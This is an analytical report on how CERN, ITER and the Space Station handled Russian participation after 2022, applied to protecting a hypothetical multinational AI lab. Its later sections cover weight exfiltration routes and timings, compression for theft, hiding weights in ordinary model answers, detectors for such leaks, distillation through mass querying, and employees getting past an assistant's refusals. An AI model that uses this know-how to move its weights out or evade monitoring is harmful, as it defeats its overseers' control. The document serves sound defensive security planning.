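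On 25 March the Council stopped CERN from taking on new people from Russian institutes. It also suspended joint events and withdrew CERN scientists from Russian scientific committees. By then CERN's managers had suspended all exchanges of money, materials and staff with Russia. People who already worked on the experiments could continue.

CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia dated from 2019. According to CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), it ran for five years and then renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' written notice. The Council could therefore end the agreement without breaking it, and in June 2022 it announced that it intended to let the agreement expire, which gave the experiments more than two years to prepare. Fabiola Gianotti, CERN's director-general, said in Research Professional News' *Cooperation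 agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry* that this left "the door ajar" if conditions improved.

In December 2023, the CERN Council confirmed its decision to end cooperation with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024 (CERN, 2023). Russia's foreign ministry called the decision politicised and unacceptable.

### Who lost access to CERN

About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Several hundred of them came from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, which the CERN Council treated separately. In September 2024, CERN expected the end of the collaboration to affect about 500 people (The Moscow Times, 2024). The day before it ended, fewer than 350 still belonged to Russian institutes, and blue News' *Cern ends collaboration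 with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024) adds that most of them did not live in Geneva.

CERN's exclusion of Russian scientists depended on their employer. The Council's resolution, quoted in World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*, exempted "scientists of Russian nationality affiliated with other institutes", so a Russian citizen on the staff of a German university could stay. By contrast, NASA's 2025 policy barred Chinese citizens with US visas regardless of their employer.

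Russian physicists could stay at CERN if they found a new employer, and about 90 did so by joining institutes in Europe or the United States. Colleagues had spent two and a half years helping them look. CERN gave priority to people it needed to run the accelerator or the experiments, and to those who could not safely return to Russia, such as scientists who had signed statements against the Russian government. Those who lived near Geneva and did not find a new employer lost their visas as well as their access to CERN.

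CERN and its partners also had to replace the contributions Russia had promised. Joachim Mnich, CERN's director for research and computing, valued these at 50 million Swiss francs in equipment for upgrading the accelerator and experiments, spread over several years, plus 2.3 million francs a year for running the experiments. CERN could afford this because it spends more than a billion francs a year. The Russian scientists' skills were harder to replace. They had helped to design, build and operate ATLAS, one of the largest detectors, and colleagues had to learn their jobs before they left. Mnich thought that this handover had worked in most cases but that science might suffer in a few.

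### The exception for Dubna

JINR has 16 member countries and its own agreement with CERN. In March 2022 the CERN Council suspended JINR's observer status and decided to start no new projects with it. Existing projects could continue with the scientists already involved.

In June 2024 the CERN Council considered ending its agreement with Dubna. According to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*, this required a two-thirds majority, which supporters did not get. Many countries abstained, and only Hungary was clearly opposed. CERN's cooperation agreements normally renew automatically, so abstaining had the same effect as voting to keep the agreement.

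The agreement now runs for another five years. In April 2026 it allowed 321 JINR scientists to be associated with CERN, according to Physics World's *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research ‘deeply embedded’ in Russia’s military efforts* (2026). CERN had counted 305 users from JINR in December 2024, so the limits do not seem to have reduced their number. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reported that Russian physicists could still join CERN projects by taking a job at JINR. CERN was planning to close this route but would let people with existing contracts stay.

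The most prominent critic of the exception is Tetiana Berger-Hrynova, a Ukrainian-born physicist at France's national research centre who works on ATLAS. She points out that Russia provides nearly 80 percent of JINR's budget and 93 percent of its employees, and that the institute works with at least 78 Russian bodies under sanctions for supplying the military. Russia also makes cruise missiles in Dubna, the town where JINR is based. In a 2026 report, she argues that JINR scientists helped build up Russia's arms industry by training staff and passing on knowledge, and that they can still travel to European laboratories and bring technology back.

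These links make technology transfer plausible, but Physics World's account of her report includes no case of anything from CERN ending up in a weapon. JINR did not comment. Ukraine imposed sanctions on the institute in August 2025.

Supporters of the exception want to keep a channel open to Russian scientists. CERN's spokesman told Swissinfo that JINR was an international body, like CERN. Relations with JINR include the 321 scientists and its part in a Russian centre that processes data from the Large Hadron Collider, so the spokesman understated them when he said they were now only symbolic.

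### ITER takes delivery of a Russian magnet

Russia's largest contribution to ITER is poloidal field coil 1 (PF1), a ring-shaped magnet. It is nine metres across, weighs about 160 tonnes and sits at the top of the reactor, where it helps to shape the plasma. The coil passed its factory tests in Saint Petersburg soon after the invasion. Petrov (2022) reported on 4 April, in *Smallest poloidal field coil ready for shipment*, that ITER's specialists had confirmed the results.

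Russia's coil for ITER should have left in May 2022, but the European Union had closed its ports to Russian ships, according to EurAsian Times' *Russia Dispatches Gigantic 200-Ton Magnet For The Int. Thermonuclear Reactor*. It sailed on 1 November 2022 and reached the site on 10 February 2023 (ITER, 2023). Meanwhile, Russia was sending electrical equipment overland. In Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia*, an ITER spokesman said that the war had had "remarkably little effect" on delays.

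EU sanctions allowed exceptions for this trade. National authorities may license dual-use exports to Russia for civil nuclear research. The EU's 2022 ban on supporting Russian public bodies also exempts cooperation under the ITER Agreement. The port closure applied to ships, so it delayed the coil but did not ban it.

There is no public sign that ITER restricted its Russian staff, and no public figure for how many it employs. Russian engineers still work there alongside Europeans, and Russia still pays its share of the project, according to Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene*, a Romanian summary of Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). Russia's other contributions include gyrotrons (which heat the plasma with high-frequency waves), the vessel's upper ports and equipment that protects the magnets' power supply. Rosatom, the Russian state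 nuclear company, puts the total at 25 systems.

ITER's relations with Russia became closer in 2026. On 4 June Barabaschi, ITER's Director-General, was in Saint Petersburg to sign an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, a Russian nuclear research centre. ITER (2026) says the agreement covers exchanging scientific information, joint research, and training young scientists and engineers. In July Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, visited the ITER site. According to JINR's *Grigory Trubnikov visited ITER* (2026), his delegation included the director of JINR, the institute whose work with CERN the Council had restricted.

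Some European politicians object to Russia's role in ITER. In 2025 three members of the European Parliament asked the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, whether the EU would phase out its dependence on Russia in the project. He replied that ITER's rules let a member withdraw but do not let the others exclude it. Andrea Wechsler, one of the three, found this answer inadequate and called for a security review of Russia's role.

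### NASA and Roscosmos exchange seats

The United States still reviewed exports to Russia for government space cooperation case by case, so NASA and Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, could keep running the station together. In July 2022 they agreed to exchange crew seats without payment. Frank Rubio flew on a Russian Soyuz that September, and Anna Kikina flew on a SpaceX Crew Dragon in October.

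The exchange keeps at least one American and one Russian on the station even if one type of capsule cannot fly. Both sides want this because Americans run the American half of the station and Russians run the Russian half. The agencies needed a backup in December 2022, when the Soyuz that had carried Rubio lost its coolant. NASA prepared a place for him in a SpaceX capsule in case the crew had to evacuate before Russia could send a replacement Soyuz.

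Russia needed the help three years later, when a launch in late 2025 damaged the pad it used for crews at Baikonur, Kazakhstan. Gizmodo described this as the loss of Russia's ability to launch people to the station. Until engineers repaired the pad, Russia could send people up only on American capsules.

The exchange involves only a few people each year, but the two halves of the station depend on each other constantly. Russian engines and fuel help keep the station in orbit and pointing the right way. The American side supplies much of the Russian side's electricity, and its gyroscopes do most of the routine steering. NASA has reduced its dependence by using American cargo ships to raise the orbit, first a Cygnus in 2022 and then a Dragon in 2024. These ships have not replaced everything the Russian engines do.

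In July 2022 the new head of Roscosmos, Yuri Borisov, said that Russia would leave the International Space Station after 2024. The following year Russia agreed to stay until 2028, while the other partners plan to continue until 2030. NASA (2025) announced a crew for a long stay from February 2026 that included two Americans, a French astronaut and the cosmonaut Andrey Fedyaev.

### The cosmonaut who left Crew-12

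Fedyaev replaced Oleg Artemyev on that flight, Crew-12. In early December 2025, Roscosmos announced that Artemyev had been "transferred to another job". The Insider gave a different reason in a report relayed by Gizmodo, alleging that he had photographed SpaceX documents during training and used his phone to take secret information out, in breach of US security rules. Gregory Trishkin, a launch analyst, told The Insider that his sources had confirmed a violation and that an investigation had begun.

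The allegation rests on unnamed sources cited by The Insider and Trishkin, and nobody has proved it in public. Roscosmos did not address the reported investigation, and neither NASA nor SpaceX had commented on Artemyev's removal when The Moscow Times (2025) covered the story on 3 December.

SpaceNews' *Roscosmos replaces cosmonaut on next Crew Dragon mission to ISS* says it was unclear whether the cosmonaut had meant to collect sensitive information. It says that taking the pictures would have breached ITAR whatever his motive, and that he could lose his visa. Whether this was legal would probably depend on what the pictures showed and on the terms of the approval for his training. SpaceX presumably had permission to show him some controlled data, since he could not train to fly in the capsule without seeing its controls and manuals. That permission would not necessarily have allowed him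 to take copies from California to Moscow.

### Why the three projects responded differently

Each side's need for the other's equipment best explains why cooperation continued on the Space Station. All the other partners had imposed sanctions on Russia, so a break would have been likely on political grounds alone, but nobody could shut down half of the station without endangering the crew. The European Space Agency's decisions support this explanation. In March 2022 it suspended ExoMars, a joint mission due to put a European rover on Mars with a Russian lander, and accepted a delay of several years, but it remained in the Space Station partnership with Russia.

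Technical dependence explains less about ITER. Leonid Khimchenko, a scientist at Russia's ITER centre, told AFP that the reactor would not work without the Russian coil. He had an interest in saying so, but the coil's role in controlling the plasma supports his claim. Yet the coil arrived in February 2023, and ITER and Russia grew closer afterwards. ITER may still have needed Russian gyrotrons, but it did not have to sign an agreement on training and research to get them.

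The treaties gave the projects very different ways out:

| | CERN | ITER | Space Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's position in early 2022 | Observer with a five-year cooperation agreement | Full member | Partner |
| Can the others remove it? | Yes, by giving notice before the agreement renews | No | No |
| Can it leave? | Yes, in the same way | Yes, since 2017, but it still owes its share of construction | Yes, with a year's notice |
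| What continues after it leaves? | Rules on published results do not change | Existing licences and obligations | Duties to protect data received under Article 19 |

CERN's convention lets two-thirds of the member states expel a member that fails to meet its obligations, but the Council did not need that power against Russia, an outside partner. The EU has fewer options than any other ITER member because, as the host, it cannot withdraw. It would also need Russia's consent to change the ITER agreement to allow expulsion.

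Lapenko (2026), an analyst at the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group, argues that a lack of political will, rather than the law, keeps Europe from breaking with Russia in ITER, and she cites CERN's break with Russia as evidence. CERN is a poor comparison, because it only had to let an agreement expire. But she is right that the treaty is not the only reason cooperation in ITER has continued. The treaty protects Russia's membership, but it did not require ITER to make a new agreement with the Kurchatov Institute or the EU to license every controlled export to Russia.

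The vote on Dubna shows how much politics mattered at CERN. The Council could have ended both agreements but chose to end only the one with Russia. Most of CERN's members are European, and Ukraine has been an associate member since 2016, so support for breaking with the Russian government was strong. A two-thirds majority was harder to reach against the international institute at Dubna, whose other members were not at war with Ukraine.

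ITER's membership favoured Russia because China and India, which have not joined the Western sanctions, sit on its Council. Europe pays the largest share of the costs, but it could not have outvoted them on whether Russia stayed. The treaty and the membership explain more of why Russia stayed than the need for Russian parts does.

### What departing staff could take with them

Physicists leaving CERN took home what they had learned from building and running its detectors. CERN would name them on publications for another year, and roughly 100 doctoral students who had to leave could use its data for a year to finish their theses.

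In February 2026 Gennady Krasnikov, president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, told RIA Novosti (2026) that a programme to employ physicists returning from CERN would start that year. He expected them to help with large Russian research facilities, including a new X-ray source near Novosibirsk and the NICA collider in Dubna. Most of what the physicists knew was published or would be, so export law gave CERN little reason to stop them from helping. Sasha Glazov, a physicist from Dubna who works at Germany's DESY laboratory, warned that young Russians cut off from CERN might use their skills for military work instead.

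Unpublished chip designs were more sensitive, but probably few people at Russian institutes had worked with them, because Russia had no authorised design centre. CERN could also ask for borrowed equipment back, though sanctions and the halt in shipments would have made it harder to return.

A cosmonaut training with SpaceX learns how to operate a Crew Dragon, which reveals much less than a design file. The alleged photographs would matter because a picture of a document can preserve details that a trainee would soon forget. If Russia left the partnership, only its continuing promise under Article 19 would protect the marked data already in Moscow.

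Russian engineers at ITER could bring home more technical knowledge than Russian staff at the International Space Station or CERN, because they can see the whole machine being assembled. ITER's confidentiality rules limit what they may pass on, but Russia would keep its free licence for public fusion research even if it withdrew from the project.

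## What a multinational AI lab would have to protect

Scientists who leave an AI lab could take more valuable knowledge with them than the Russian physicists who left CERN did, because companies keep many of their best training methods secret and some are short enough to remember.

### The assets

AI companies publish little about the size of what they protect, so the table gives rough estimates. The estimates are for a model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) and training data of 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text).

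| Asset | Rough size | Who needs it every day | Can a person remember it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 2 terabytes, at two bytes per parameter | The servers that run the model, and a few engineers who manage the files | No |
| Training methods | A few pages of settings, or thousands of lines of code | Most researchers and training engineers | The main points, yes |
| Training data | About 60 terabytes of text, but only a few pages for the recipe that selects and mixes it | Data engineers | The recipe, but not the text |
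| Chip-level software, which makes processors calculate and exchange results efficiently | Thousands to millions of lines of code | A small group of specialists, although every training run uses it | The main ideas, but not the code |
| Unpublished results about what fails | A sentence or a short report | Researchers planning the next experiment | Yes |

Two terabytes of model weights fit on a wallet-sized drive, but nobody could memorise them, since reading them out at one parameter per second would take more than 30,000 years. Most employees can do their work by querying the model, as customers do, so a laboratory can keep the weights on a few guarded machines.

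A thief who got the weights could run the model without learning how to train one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that many safeguards against misuse are part of the weights, so a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version.

Training methods resemble the manufacturing know-how that ITER's members kept from each other, but researchers in a joint laboratory would need them every day. An engineer might remember which settings keep a large training run stable and explain them to a new employer in an afternoon.

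Knowledge of a failed experiment is even easier to take to a rival. Suppose a laboratory spends three months on a technique and finds that it works in small models but not in large ones. A researcher who moves to a rival could describe the result in one sentence and save it from running the same experiment, and her old employer might never find out.

A joint laboratory would also have to stop its own members from tampering with the model. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls for security standards that keep weights, training data and new algorithms confidential, and keep models free from unauthorised changes and "secret loyalties". For example, one country's engineers might secretly train a shared model to favour their government. The other members would want to inspect those engineers' work, but closer inspection would teach them more about how to train such a model themselves.

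### Security since RAND's 2024 levels

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, defined five levels of security for model weights, from SL1 to SL5. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that a company at SL3 could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders, but that protection against a determined state requires SL4 or SL5. Belfield wrote that no AI company had yet reached SL3.

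Others have since begun to turn RAND's levels into standards. The SL5 Task Force is developing standards for protecting weights against the most capable states. *AI Integrity* proposes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for AI developers, with three levels based on RAND's approach.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some AI companies had promised by early 2026 to protect their model weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that would restrict internal access to its training systems, code and parameters only after it saw evidence that its models had certain dangerous abilities. By then, employees might already have seen the methods that produced those abilities.

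In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still ranked protecting model weights from the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. It suggested special hardware to keep custody of the weights. States that had agreed on who could use a model, and where, might then be able to check that everyone was complying.

Even with enough money, a new laboratory could not reach this level of security quickly. According to the International AI Safety Report, securing buildings and the hardware supply would take years, and companies lack the classified information about threats that governments have. A multinational laboratory might have trouble getting such information from its own members. The United States, for instance, would hesitate to tell an organisation with Chinese managers how it detects Chinese spies.

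Screening staff would be just as awkward. Belfield describes what SL4 or SL5 could involve, based on practice at government sites. Employees may have to hold a particular citizenship and have no close friends or relatives in adversarial states, in case someone threatens them. They may need permission to attend conferences abroad. They work in windowless rooms without their own phones, and often without ordinary office software. Belfield expects such rules to slow research and make recruitment harder. In a laboratory that included both China and the United States, the rule on relatives would exclude most of one side's scientists.

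### American export law in late 2026

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to its control list. It applied to closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a related provision extended it to some weights produced abroad. The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also required licences for advanced chips worldwide.

Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new rule rescinded it and removed entry 4E091, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

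The old entry classed model weights as technology, so a laboratory would have needed deemed-export licences for some of its foreign staff unless the rule exempted them. Commerce has since deleted the entry, which now matters only as a precedent for future controls.

Training methods are probably also outside the list, which does not appear to have an entry for general ways of training a model. If so, a laboratory in California could normally show an unpublished training method to a Chinese employee without a licence, unless the rules on prohibited users and uses applied. Commerce controls some software and technology associated with advanced chips. A laboratory that designed its own processors would have to check which of its files these controls covered and whether showing them to employees counted as an export.

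American export law therefore gives little protection to the secrets that staff could most easily take with them. A joint laboratory would have to rely mainly on employment contracts and trade-secret law, unless a government classified the work. The Commerce Department could also add the methods to its control list, but the laboratory would then need to apply for licences for foreign staff who already knew them.

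The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capacity. An Nvidia H100, introduced in 2022, has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, which is far too few to train a leading model.

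If a Chinese company took part in a joint laboratory and used its computers remotely, the laboratory's chip suppliers would probably need licences from the US Commerce Department, which would review applications case by case. The licence requirement, like CERN's exclusion of Russian institutes, depends on where the employer is based, not on its employees' citizenship.

This is a change of policy. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), Commerce had advised that providing computing power was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. Commerce had also supported a bill that would have given it more authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed that authority. The new rule may therefore face a legal challenge. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in *BIS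 Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

### Who would belong, and who would see what

Several researchers have proposed government projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as people. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a design for a European institution for general-purpose AI.

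Two other plans give the United States the leading role. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) takes Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, as its model. Belfield wants a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western companies.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the US government alone and takes no position on whether it should exist.

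| Plan | Members | Who may see sensitive work | Treatment of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Open to all states that ban advanced AI development elsewhere | Vetted scientists working in separate compartments | Could lead the project together with the United States |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | EU and associated European states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada at first | Full members; partial members have access only to less sensitive work | No specific rule, but sensitive technology must not reach "geopolitical competitors" |
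| Forethought | Nine founders, led by the United States; other states and large companies can buy shares | Founders each hold part of the encrypted weights; no detailed rules for staff | Invited to join, but not as a founder |
| Belfield | The United States, allies such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and companies | The US government has the most access, and its security agencies protect the project | Excluded, but could receive edited safety results |
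| Hastings-Woodhouse | The United States | Government project staff, overseen by a board of technical experts | No specific rule; the project would track adversaries' progress and prepare for talks with them |

Under Forethought's proposal, the lab's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If the technology allows, six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model's weights. This rule is mainly meant to stop the United States, which would hold 52 percent of the votes and half of the computing power, from taking the model for itself. Leaders from every founding member could also shut down the data centres.

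Splitting the encrypted weights would protect a stored copy well. But computers generally have to decrypt weights before using them, so whoever controlled a running machine might be able to copy the decrypted weights unless special hardware prevented it. The split would not protect the training methods, because researchers at the AI company or companies hired to develop the model would know them.

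Forethought's plan would also require a change in American policy, because it would give members the right to buy advanced chips, which Chinese companies can currently buy only with an American licence.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose dividing the work by sensitivity rather than dividing the model weights. Universities and companies across Europe could take part in less sensitive research, while in-house teams would do the secret work with very little outside help. Even a company from a full member state could lose access because of ties to an untrusted government. The institution could also suspend or expel a member for passing on technology without permission, a power that ITER's members do not have.

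The European institution would reveal less about its models as they became more dangerous. It would start by publishing weights for anyone to use, then license the weights of riskier models to approved companies. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and let customers send questions to its own servers.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose the strictest rules for staff. The laboratory would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would face background checks and monitoring of their private lives. They could go to prison for revealing secrets and could not work on similar projects after leaving. The ban on similar work is meant to stop scientists from using what they know elsewhere. However, a court in Singapore, which the plan suggests as a possible location, could do little about a scientist who had returned to Beijing or Washington. The laboratory would need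 that scientist's government to enforce the ban, even if the government wanted the knowledge for itself.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the 2026 chip rule requires an American licence for advanced chips sent to Singapore, with an exception for certain buyers with US headquarters. The United States could therefore deny chips to a laboratory in Singapore, even if the other members had agreed to build it there.

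Hausenloy and colleagues argue that large projects can keep secrets, citing the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and employed 130,000 people at its peak. Belfield draws the opposite lesson from the same project. It hid its work from the public much better than from the Soviet Union, the government that most wanted to copy it. Klaus Fuchs, one of the project's scientists, gave its secrets to the Soviets. He was a German refugee with British citizenship, so limiting a laboratory to allies would not have kept him out.

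Belfield accepts that a partnership with allies would be less secure than a purely American project, though he expects it to be more secure than a private company. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that even a purely American project prepare a response to the theft of its model weights.

None of the plans offers a rival state full membership with its own engineers on site, as ITER does for Russia and China. MAGIC comes closest, but Hausenloy and colleagues admit that including everyone may conflict with security. They suggest that many states could join the ban on development outside the project while only a few take part in the most advanced research. China might therefore help govern the project without its scientists seeing the most important work.

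### The comparison with CERN

Supporters of a "CERN for AI" have a good argument about cost. European states founded CERN partly because particle accelerators had become too expensive for small countries, and leading AI models need similarly expensive equipment. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that the institution they propose would cost €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years, mostly for data centres.

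Belfield agrees about the cost but rejects the comparison on security. He argues that CERN, ITER and the Space Station could include rivals because their work had few military uses, whereas advanced AI could affect the balance of power between states. He considers a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable". He suggests the F-35 fighter aircraft as a closer comparison. The countries that helped pay for it belonged to three tiers, which determined how much technology each received.

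Belfield somewhat understates the military value of the older projects, given the Space Station's radiation-hardened parts and ITER's tritium. But the partners could work around the most sensitive items. CERN, for example, could publish its physics without publishing its chip designs. In an AI laboratory, the model is both the main research result and one of the things most worth stealing, so publishing the result could disclose what the laboratory needs to protect.

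Petropoulos and colleagues use CERN's name but change much of its design. They would organise research like ARPA, the American defence research agency, and they expect to license models to companies. They still want openness to be the normal practice, with secrecy only where security requires it. This is realistic while the institution works on basic research, but it becomes harder if the institution succeeds in building leading models, because its most valuable work would then become secret.

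Hausenloy and colleagues write that CERN scientists who work with classified information need a secret-level clearance, but this claim is doubtful. They give no source, and classified research would be surprising under CERN's convention. CERN therefore offers little experience in keeping scientific methods secret from some of the people who work there.

### When an AI assistant can read every compartment

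At the Space Station, ITER and CERN, managers decided which people could see a document or enter a room. AI laboratories increasingly give AI assistants the same documents their staff use. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May. This is the company's own figure, and it measures Claude's share of the code rather than of the research. An assistant needs to read a great deal of a laboratory's code to write that much of it.

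Such an assistant could carry information between compartments. This risk is inferred from how assistants work, not from a known breach. Suppose a data engineer is allowed to see the training data but not the training methods. She asks the assistant why last night's run was slow. It searches all of the laboratory's files and explains that a new training method uses more memory. She has now learned about the method without opening a forbidden file, and the file records do not show it.

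The laboratory could let the assistant read only what its user is allowed to read. That would prevent this leak, but the assistant might no longer find the cause of the slow run.

File permissions offer less protection if the laboratory has trained the assistant on its own code and research notes, because the assistant may then reveal a secret method without opening any file. Developers can train it to refuse certain questions, but a determined employee may get around the refusals. The assistant might also use the method in code it writes for another team, whose members could work out the method from the code. A separate assistant for each compartment would reduce these risks, but it would cost more, and each assistant could draw on less of the laboratory's work.

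An assistant trained in this way would also be more valuable to a thief, because its weights might reveal some of the laboratory's methods. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that internal models increase the threat from insiders and are targets for theft. However, it says that a model used only inside a company is probably no easier to steal than one offered to the public, and may be harder.

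Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a board set limits on how much authority automated research systems have. A multinational laboratory would also need to limit what these systems can read and who can see their output. Its technology control plan would have to list each system, the files it can open or was trained on, and the people who may use it. If a system showed controlled technology to a foreign employee, this would probably count legally as a release by the laboratory, just as if a colleague had explained the technology. The laboratory could at least record every question and answer, which it could not do with informal conversations between colleagues.

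## Applying the three projects' rules to an AI lab

The Space Station, ITER and CERN protected sensitive knowledge in five main ways. They limited the use of design data, accepted finished parts, controlled access person by person, excluded some states and published what did not need to be secret. The example of a hypothetical laboratory shows how each would work with software.

### Three members, two of them rivals

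Three governments, A, B and C, train one AI model together. Staff from all three work at the same site. A and C are strategic rivals, and B is on good terms with both.

| Member | What it contributes | What it wants to keep from its partners |
|---|---|---|
| A | The site and the chips | The software that makes its chips work together efficiently |
| B | The training data | The recipe for choosing and mixing the text |
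| C | The method for post-training | The method, and its records of what failed |

In the first stage of training, the model runs on A's chips and learns to predict the text in B's data. This produces a raw model that contains a lot of knowledge but is not very useful. The next stage is post-training. In one common form, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores its answers, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

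C's contribution is the easiest to take and use elsewhere. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that post-training methods can greatly improve a model at low cost. Its example is training models on people's ratings of their answers. Anyone who had stolen this technique before publication could have used it to improve every later model they trained.

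C has to protect its method from A as well as from outsiders, such as a foreign intelligence service. An outsider must first break in, but A's engineers already have accounts and badges, and A owns the machines.

### How long a theft would take

Suppose the model has one trillion parameters and the laboratory stores each in one byte. The weights then take up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If only 10 gigabytes a day can leave the site over the network, sending out all the weights would take 100 days.

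| What leaves the site | Size | Time at 10 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, at two bytes per parameter | 2 terabytes | 200 days |
| Weights, at one byte per parameter | 1 terabyte | 100 days |
| Weights, compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter | 144 gigabytes | About 14 days |
| C's method, written out in a few pages | 10 kilobytes | Less than a tenth of a second |

The figure for the compressed model comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). They compressed a small model by this much and, after some retraining, recovered nearly all of its accuracy on a general knowledge test. They did not test a trillion-parameter model, but their results suggest that larger models may be easier to compress. A laboratory should therefore plan for weeks rather than months.

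A limit on outgoing data is useful because it works even if nobody recognises the attack. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes can leave, a thief cannot take more than that. In the SL5 Task Force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues propose building the limit into hardware, so that it holds even if an attacker controls the software. They warn that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people outside need.

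A laboratory that served the public from the same site could not keep to 10 gigabytes a day. Companies often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes daily, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). At 1,000 gigabytes a day, a thief could smuggle out the one-terabyte model in one day by hiding it in ordinary answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose having a trusted computer repeat some of the model's work and check that the answers match. They estimate that this would stretch the theft to more than 200 days.

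Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) later found, in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, that a simple alarm based on the earlier method went off on nearly all normal traffic. Their own version adds up weak evidence over many answers. It caught every attack by a less informed intruder, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms in the tests. It missed some slower leaks by an intruder who knew more about the system. They conclude that such leaks might be too slow to steal weights but could still carry small secrets.

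C's method is one of those small secrets. It is 100 million times smaller than the weights, so any limit on outgoing data that allows staff to send an email would also allow someone to send out the method.

The limit protects the weights from hackers and, to some extent, from B's and C's engineers. It restrains A much less, because A runs the building and could carry the weights out on a drive. C would want its own guards at the exits, much as the United States guards its rockets at British spaceports.

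### Free interface data and marked design data

Under Article 19 of the Space Station agreement, partners normally exchanged interface data freely and could attach notices limiting the use of design data. In the laboratory, C would tell A how many chips its method needs, how much memory each must have, and what file format it reads and writes. C would mark its source code, settings and records of failed experiments for use only on the joint model. B would describe the languages and file structure of its data and mark the recipe for producing that data in the same way.

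With this information, A's engineers could schedule the work and connect the pieces without learning how post-training works. Security staff could also use the notices to see which files to lock, but the notices would not stop an outsider who got past the lock.

A software interface reveals more than a docking mechanism does. If C suddenly asks for twice as much memory, A's engineers may guess what kind of technique it is using. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that outsiders can easily notice some methods from a system's behaviour, while others leave no obvious trace.

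If a method leaves no trace, C may never know whether A has respected the notice. NASA could ask a Russian company where each electronic part was, but an engineer who has learned a technique cannot return it. If A's national laboratory starts using the same method a year later, A can say that its own researchers discovered it, and this may be true.

### Delivering a finished component

ITER's members could deliver cable that passed common tests without sharing how they made it. In the AI lab, B would deliver a finished data set, and C would take the raw model away and return a post-trained one. The members would agree on acceptance tests for both in advance. A could train a small model on a sample of B's data and check that it reached a certain score. B could write the test questions for C's model and keep them secret until delivery, so that C could not prepare the model for them.

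This would protect B's recipe fairly well, because the finished text does not show everything that B rejected or why. It would not protect the text itself, because A's machines have to read it and A could keep a copy.

For C, a delivered model gives away much more than a delivered cable, because the holder of a model can copy it with almost no effort, whereas anyone who wanted another cable had to manufacture it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that access to the weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them.

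A member can also imitate the model without having the file, by asking the model a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation. According to the blog post *You Can't Keep a Secret That Answers Questions* (Iris, 2026), Anthropic alleges that three Chinese laboratories did this to its model Claude, using about 24,000 unauthorised accounts and 16 million exchanges.

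The limit on outgoing data would barely slow the transfer of 16 million answers off the site. If each answer is about 500 words long, or 3 kilobytes, they total 48 gigabytes and could leave the site in five days.

Limiting how many questions each person can ask would help more. If 500 of A's researchers each asked 100 questions a day, they would need 320 days to ask 16 million, and the laboratory could look for unusual patterns in the meantime. But researchers increasingly use automated systems that query the model, so a limit low enough to prevent imitation might also block useful work.

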